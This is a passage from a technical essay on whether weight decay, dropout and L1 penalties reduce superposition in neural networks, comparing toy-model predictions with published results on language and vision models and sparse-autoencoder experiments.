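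A weight penalty also moves a network past the point of lowest error during training, so weakening its features further raises the error faster. For a feature with frequency 0.05 and importance 1, lowering its strength from 1 to 0.99 raises the expected error by about 0.0000017. In a network trained with λ = 0.01, the feature's strength is already 0.70, and lowering it to 0.69 raises the error by about 0.0001, or 60 times as much. The argument that a small reduction adds almost no error therefore applies best to networks trained without regularization, and less well to language models already trained with weight decay.

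The benefit of a small reduction in superposition may be as small as its downside. In the earlier example with 10,000 features, removing the rarest 10% lowers k·log(n/k) only from about 69 to 67. An SAE that misses a feature because of the SAE's threshold, or because the feature shares an entry with an antipodal partner, may still miss it after such a small change.

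## Do real vision and language networks respond as the toy models do?

Real networks agree with the toy models on some points, but nobody seems to have tested in a large network whether changing one of the three regularizers changes how many features a layer represents. Language models show strong superposition even though engineers train them with weight decay, which removes most features from a toy model. Stronger decay makes some properties easier to read from their activations, and dropout may lead them to store facts redundantly, but both results have other possible explanations. (The calculations in this section are illustrations, not published results, except where a source is named.)

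### Tokens that share dimensions

Liu and colleagues compared their toy model with four families of openly available language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. A language model's output matrix has one row for each token, which is a word or piece of a word, in its vocabulary. The dot product of a row with the final activations gives that token's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and its row as the feature's direction. On this reading, more than 50,000 features share at most a few thousand dimensions.

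No model had a row of length zero, so Liu and colleagues concluded that the models represent every token and are in strong superposition. They scaled every row to length 1 and measured the overlaps. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, as in toy models with strong superposition, although the data were too noisy for them to fit a line.

The overlaps alone are weak evidence that training arranged the rows as it does in the toy model, because random directions in m dimensions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m. For the toy models, Liu and colleagues also checked that most overlaps varied less than those of random vectors, but they don't report this comparison for the language models.

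The loss gives stronger support. Liu and colleagues measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted the formula

L = C / m^a + L₀

Here C and a are the same for all models, while L₀ has a separate value for each combination of model family and text collection. L₀ covers loss that doesn't depend on width, such as the uncertainty in language itself. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the value of 1 that the toy model gives under strong superposition. The exponent inferred from published results on Chinchilla, another family of language models, was similar, at 0.88 ± 0.06. Token frequencies were roughly proportional to 1/rank, and with such frequencies a toy model without superposition would improve only very slowly as it widened.

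But the wider models in a family usually have more layers too, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth must account for part of the improvement. They would expect an exponent near 1 if the loss from limited depth falls at a similar rate, but they didn't measure that rate.

Researchers usually hope to find features other than tokens inside a network, such as a text being in French. The evidence for those features comes from SAEs. Bereska and colleagues applied their entropy-based count to Pythia-70M, a small language model, using SAEs that other researchers had trained. In one early layer, about 21,000 SAE entries became active. The paper's text gives 5,600 effective features for this layer and a figure caption gives 10,000, but both numbers are more than ten times the number of neurons. Attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, had the fewest effective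 features.

### Why does ordinary decay leave rare tokens in place?

Liu and colleagues' toy models kept nearly all their features only when a negative decay coefficient pulled the feature vectors towards length 1. Language models keep a vector for every token without any such pull. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this difference and suggest two possible causes, but say they did not study them.

One difference between the toy models and language models is the loss function. In the toy model, a feature with a zero vector and no bias has an output of zero, which is correct whenever the feature is absent. With softmax, a token with a zero vector gets a score of 0 on every input, which still gives it some probability. Making the token less likely requires a nonzero vector that points away from the activations.

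If 25,000 rare tokens had zero vectors and the output layer had no biases, the correct token would need a score of about 14.7 to keep their combined probability at 1%. If the rare tokens' vectors gave them scores of −5 instead, the correct token would need only 9.7. The gradient therefore acts on a rare token's vector even when the token is absent, whereas in the toy model an absent feature with a correct output of zero contributes no error of its own. A long vector may mainly help the model avoid predicting a token, so counting nonzero vectors can overstate how many tokens the model predicts well.

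Width, the other suggested cause, can't be the whole explanation. In m dimensions, at most about m²/2 vectors can have nearly equal overlaps. Language models are wide enough for their vocabularies to fit within this limit, since a vocabulary of 50,000 needs only about 320 dimensions. But some of Liu and colleagues' toy models were also wide enough. The widest had 1,024 neurons for 10,240 features, so m²/2 was about 50 times the number of features. With a weight decay of 0.1, it still kept only about one feature per neuron.

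Decay is not obviously too weak in language models either. The usual value there is also 0.1, but the total effect depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. In the toy model with 1,024 neurons, a weight that received no gradient would have shrunk by a factor of roughly 400 over the run. It would shrink by about the same factor in a language model with a peak learning rate of 0.0006 that falls steadily to zero over 200,000 steps. Of these explanations, the loss function fits best. However, some training recipes exempt the token matrices from decay, and for those models we could learn nothing from the output matrix about how features respond to decay.

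Liu and colleagues' comparison can't show whether weight decay suppresses superposition in language models, because it doesn't include models that differ only in weight decay. They expect that it does, as in the toy models, and suggest that encouraging superposition could let smaller models match larger ones. As possible support, they mention nGPT, which keeps hidden states and the rows of weight matrices at unit length and trains faster. But nGPT changes much more than weight decay, so its faster training may have other causes.

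### Stronger decay during pretraining

In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of each of five language models, changing only the weight decay. They measured the loss on new text after this initial training (pretraining), then trained the models further on specific tasks (fine-tuning). The table shows which of the tested decay values worked best. Its fine-tuning results are for tasks that require step-by-step reasoning.

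| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Best decay for pretraining loss | Best decay after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five language models, the lowest loss came with at least five times the usual weight decay. The toy models give little reason to expect this, because with unlimited fresh data, decay removes useful features and raises their loss. Only the language model trained longest behaved more like the toy models, with its loss rising from 2.609 at a decay of 0.1 to 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0.

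Part of the difference probably comes from optimization. Language models rescale their activations between layers, so halving all the weights of a layer often has little effect on its output. But smaller weights make each later step larger relative to the weights, much as a higher learning rate would. Decay can therefore improve training without changing which features the model represents. The toy model has no rescaling, so smaller weights weaken its output. Rescaling doesn't restore a feature that shrinks more than the others, however, so decay could still remove rare features from a language model.

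There is some reason to expect this. Han and colleagues cite work showing that weights trained with AdamW behave like a moving average of past updates over about 1/(ηγ) steps, where η is the learning rate and γ is the weight decay. At a learning rate of 0.0003, raising the decay from 0.1 to 1.0 shortens that span from about 33,000 steps to 3,300, so whatever a model learned from a rare phrase would fade ten times as fast between occurrences. Han and colleagues also cite evidence that weight decay makes models forget individual benchmark questions that appeared in their training data.

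Their own measurements of overfitting are consistent with this. For the OLMo-2 models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the gap between validation loss and training loss shrank steadily as weight decay increased, and validation loss was lowest at a decay of 0.6. If validation loss rises at higher decay while the gap keeps shrinking, training loss must rise even faster. In that case, the model has probably lost useful information as well as memorized examples, but we can't tell from the losses whether it lost whole features.

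Han and colleagues came closest to measuring features when they trained linear probes, which are classifiers that predict a property from a weighted sum of activations. One probe separated positive from negative film reviews, and another sorted news articles into four topics. In all five groups of models, stronger weight decay tended to make the probes more accurate at every layer.

We would expect this if decay left the remaining features with less overlap, but it doesn't show that superposition fell. Sentiment and topic are common properties, so the probes would not detect the loss of rare features. Decay could also improve the probes by merging features that occur together. If it moved the directions for "superb" and "delightful" closer together, a probe could classify positive reviews more easily, although the two words would be harder to tell apart. An SAE trained on such a model might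 recover fewer separate features even though the probe improved.

### When the training text runs out

The best weight decay is much stronger when a model trains repeatedly on a small amount of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens of web text and searched for the best combination of decay, learning rate and number of passes. The best decay was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters, 1.6 for one with 300 million, and 3.2 for models with 600 million and 1.4 billion. The largest value is about 30 times the usual 0.1.

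With the usual decay, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and number of passes for each size. With the stronger decay, loss fell steadily as models grew. This agrees with the results from toy models trained on fixed data sets, in which strong decay removed the peak in test loss caused by memorization. But decay didn't help the toy models learn features from fewer examples. Kim's team measured loss and benchmark performance, so we can't tell from their results whether the regularized models learned more features or only memorized less.

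The best weight decay also depends on whether a model will be used alone or in an ensemble. Kim and colleagues trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. For a large ensemble, less decay and more passes over the data per model gave better results than the settings that were best for a single model. The researchers suggest that each model then overfits the data in a different way, which might help the ensemble learn different views of it. They relate this to a theory in which a single network learns only one of several features that would each be enough to classify an input, while separately trained networks learn different ones. If the theory applies here, the features missing from one model aren't necessarily rare or unimportant, because chance could decide which of several equally useful features it learns.

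*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) likewise found no single best weight decay. A decay of 0.1 was best with little computation, and stronger decay became best as computation increased. A decay of 1.0 became best at about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations with 100 million distinct tokens, and at about 13 times as many operations with 400 million. These thresholds come from a formula fitted to the training runs, so they are less certain than direct measurements.

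Very strong decay could also affect how features line up with neurons. By Xie and Li's result, AdamW with a decay of 3.2 limits each weight to about 0.31. A feature vector of length 1 would then have to spread over at least 11 neurons instead of lining up with one. Feature vectors in a language model need not have length 1, since the model rescales its activations, so the effect may be much weaker in practice. At a decay of 0.1, the limit rises to 10 per weight and would hardly matter.

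### Attention layers

Attention layers provide the most direct evidence that weight decay can remove directions from a real network. An attention layer has several parts, called heads. Each head has a query matrix and a key matrix, and only their product determines which earlier tokens the head draws on. The product of its value and projection matrices determines what information it passes on.

Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, proved that a squared penalty on two matrices that are multiplied together has the same minima as a penalty on the sum of the singular values of their product. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and the matrix's rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The penalty is therefore an L1 penalty on the strengths of these directions. In a simple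 linear example, a penalty of strength λ reduces each singular value s to s − λ, or to zero if λ is at least s. The one-feature toy model loses strength in the same way, because its output also depends on a product of weights.

The proof covers a penalty in the loss, but language models use AdamW, so Kobayashi and colleagues tested the prediction by experiment. They trained language models with 125 million parameters, varying the decay in the attention layers and keeping it fixed elsewhere. They measured rank as the share of singular values needed to make up 95% of their sum. Stronger decay lowered this share for both products. The same happened in a Vision Transformer, an image classifier built from attention layers, trained on ImageNet photographs.

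They also varied weight decay separately in the attention layers and in the other main type of layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). The table shows some of the results as perplexity on new text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

| Decay in MLP layers | No decay in attention | 0.1 in attention | 0.25 in attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
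| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

More decay in the MLP layers lowered perplexity across the tested range, but in attention layers it stopped helping above 0.1. Kobayashi and colleagues take this as a sign that reducing rank helps up to a point and then does harm. The benefit in MLP layers again differs from the toy model results. According to Bereska and colleagues, MLP layers also hold the most features in Pythia-70M, so if decay removed useful features, we might expect it to do the most damage there. However, the models in the decay tests were trained on only 10 billion tokens, and Han and colleagues found that the best decay value is lower when training is longer.

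Han and colleagues repeated the rank measurements on larger models and found a weaker effect. At the usual decay of 0.1, the query–key and value–projection products both kept nearly full rank. At 1.0, the rank of the query–key product fell by about half, while the value–projection product stayed close to full rank. In the Llama-2 models, the rank of the value–projection product barely changed up to a decay of 1.0 and then collapsed, along with performance. Weight decay therefore seems to push these products towards low rank, but at ordinary settings it may remove few directions from models of this size. Kobayashi and colleagues found that matching rows of the query and key matrices had nearly equal lengths in the published 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, as their theory predicts. However, a pair of matrices balanced in this way can still have full rank.

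Low rank is also different from low superposition. A head's rank limits how many independent directions it can use, but doesn't determine how many features share them. Suppose a head handles 1,000 features and its rank falls from 128 to 64. If all the features remain at full strength, their minimum possible mean squared overlap rises from 0.0068 to 0.0146. Weight decay could therefore make the features in an attention head harder to separate unless it also removed enough of them.

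### Dropout in language models

Language models have largely stopped using dropout, which limits how much the toy results on dropout matter for recent ones. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) traces the decline from an original rate of 0.5 to 0.1 in BERT, GPT-2 and T5. The reports on more recent open models such as LLaMA don't mention dropout. Large models are usually trained on each piece of text only once, so they have little opportunity to overfit and less need for dropout.

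Liu, Bauer and Manning tested whether dropout still helps in such training. They trained BERT, which fills in missing words, with and without dropout at a rate of 0.1. They also trained Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which predict the next token, with rates of 0 and 0.3. The models without dropout had lower loss. They were also better at recognizing grammatical sentences or, in BERT's case, at answering questions after fine-tuning. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training also made the Pythia models worse. On the larger Pythia model, a rate of 0.15 did less damage than 0.3.

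The toy models also had higher loss with dropout, partly because they represented fewer features. The language models' higher loss might have the same cause, but it could also come from slower learning, which Liu, Bauer and Manning observed. Pona ruled out slow learning in the toy model by comparing networks with equal loss. Telling the two causes apart in language models would require a similar comparison and some count of their features.

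An experiment on editing facts gives indirect evidence about redundancy. Liu, Bauer and Manning tried to change facts stored in the BERT models, such as by replacing the correct object of a relation with another. With MEND, which turns a training gradient into a small change to the weights, edits succeeded more often in the model without dropout once it had trained long enough. They suggest that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact, all of which an edit must change. Marshall and Kirchner predicted this kind of redundancy.

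The evidence for separate copies is limited. A second method, ReFT, which alters activations instead of weights, worked equally well on both models. Liu, Bauer and Manning attribute this to ReFT confining its edits to perpendicular directions, but they didn't look for the copies directly. Even if the copies exist, they could lie on separate neurons or overlap with other facts, so the result doesn't show that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic.

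GPT-2 offers another rough comparison, because it used dropout and Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in the GPT-2 family. Its smallest version has about 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, or about 65 tokens per dimension. In the linear toy model with a dropout rate of 0.1, representing features at full strength no longer lowers the loss once there are nine features per neuron, yet GPT-2 has a nonzero vector for every token. Softmax may again explain the difference, since small errors in the scores of unlikely tokens barely change the probabilities. GPT-2 also applies dropout to the contributions of its layers before they reach the output matrix, so the toy formula doesn't describe it exactly. Still, the comparison shows that a little dropout doesn't prevent token directions from overlapping in a language model.

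### An L1 penalty on a real layer

An L1 penalty on hidden activations is harder to study in language models because standard training doesn't include one. In an informal experiment, a researcher took one MLP layer from a small language model already trained on simple children's stories and trained a new layer to produce the same outputs from the same inputs, with an L1 penalty on the new layer's activations. The new layer had four times as many neurons, to give features more room to separate. If it computed the same function with sparse activations, its neurons might show which features the original layer used.

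The new layer only partly did this. About 29% of its neurons had almost the same outgoing weights as a neuron in the original layer, which is roughly one copy for every original neuron. These copies were active often and were no easier to interpret than the originals. Many of the other neurons were sparse and responded to a recognizable theme, such as the word "important" in a story about learning a lesson. But the copies accounted for most of the layer's function, so the neurons that were easiest to understand explained little of it.

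An SAE of the same width had a reconstruction error of 1.08, compared with 3.30 for the new layer even at the weakest penalty, and its entries were more monosemantic in a comparison of the first 50 from each. As the penalty increased, the new layer at first relied less on the copies and more on the sparse neurons, but then many neurons stopped responding to any input and the error rose again.

The SAE has an easier task in this comparison, because it rebuilds activations that it receives as input, while the new layer has to compute the original layer's outputs. The comparison is also limited because the interpretability scores came from one person's ratings. In a discussion of the work, another researcher reported better results from wider layers in a four-layer model trained on the same kind of stories. With a strong enough penalty, the copies almost disappeared and nearly all the active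 neurons seemed interpretable.

That improvement made the model worse at predicting text. The second researcher replaced one layer at a time and compared the resulting loss with the loss when that layer's output was set to zero. At the strongest penalty, the replacements recovered between 81% and 96% of the difference, depending on the layer. Replacing the layer with the lowest recovery raised the model's loss from 1.13 to 1.21. The toy models show the same conflict between monosemantic neurons and low loss.

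Neither test shows what would happen if a language model were trained with the penalty from the start. In both cases, the original layer had already learned its function without a penalty, and the new layer had to imitate it. A model trained with the penalty could learn a different function, better suited to sparse neurons. Bricken and colleagues' attempts suggest that this would still not give one feature per neuron, because cross-entropy loss can be lower when a neuron responds to several features.

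### Networks measured with the same sparse autoencoder

To test whether a regularizer makes a real network easier to decompose, researchers would need to train networks that differ only in that regularizer and apply the same SAE method to each. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this for a language model. Han and colleagues varied weight decay but used probes, while Liu, Bauer and Manning varied dropout and measured performance and editing. Bereska and colleagues did use SAEs to compare networks with different dropout rates, but only for the small networks that learned parity.

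The nearest equivalent for vision networks is Bereska and colleagues' experiment on adversarial training, which alters training images to cause mistakes. They trained image classifiers with four strengths of alteration, from none to strong, and used the same SAE settings for all of them. Each SAE had four times as many entries as the layer had neurons.

The effect depended strongly on the task and the network's width (see the section on dropout). The number of effective features as much as doubled in classifiers that distinguished two classes, but fell by up to 60% in those that distinguished ten. Single-layer networks with 8 neurons or filters lost features at every level of difficulty, while the widest ones gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, a deeper network trained on small color photographs, the early layers lost features and the later ones gained them.

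In ResNet-18, adversarial training reduced the number of features found in an early layer but increased it in a late one, so measuring only one layer would have been misleading. Adversarial training isn't one of the three regularizers, and it changes the inputs as well as the learning process. But if dropout or weight decay also acts differently in crowded and spacious layers, comparing one layer at one width could not show how the whole network responds.

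Some of the networks needed for a proper comparison are already public. Liu, Bauer and Manning's pretrained models include pairs with and without dropout, so anyone could train SAEs on both models in a pair. However, the models without dropout predict text better, so a difference in features might reflect how much each model has learned rather than a direct effect of dropout. Comparing checkpoints with equal loss would help separate the two.
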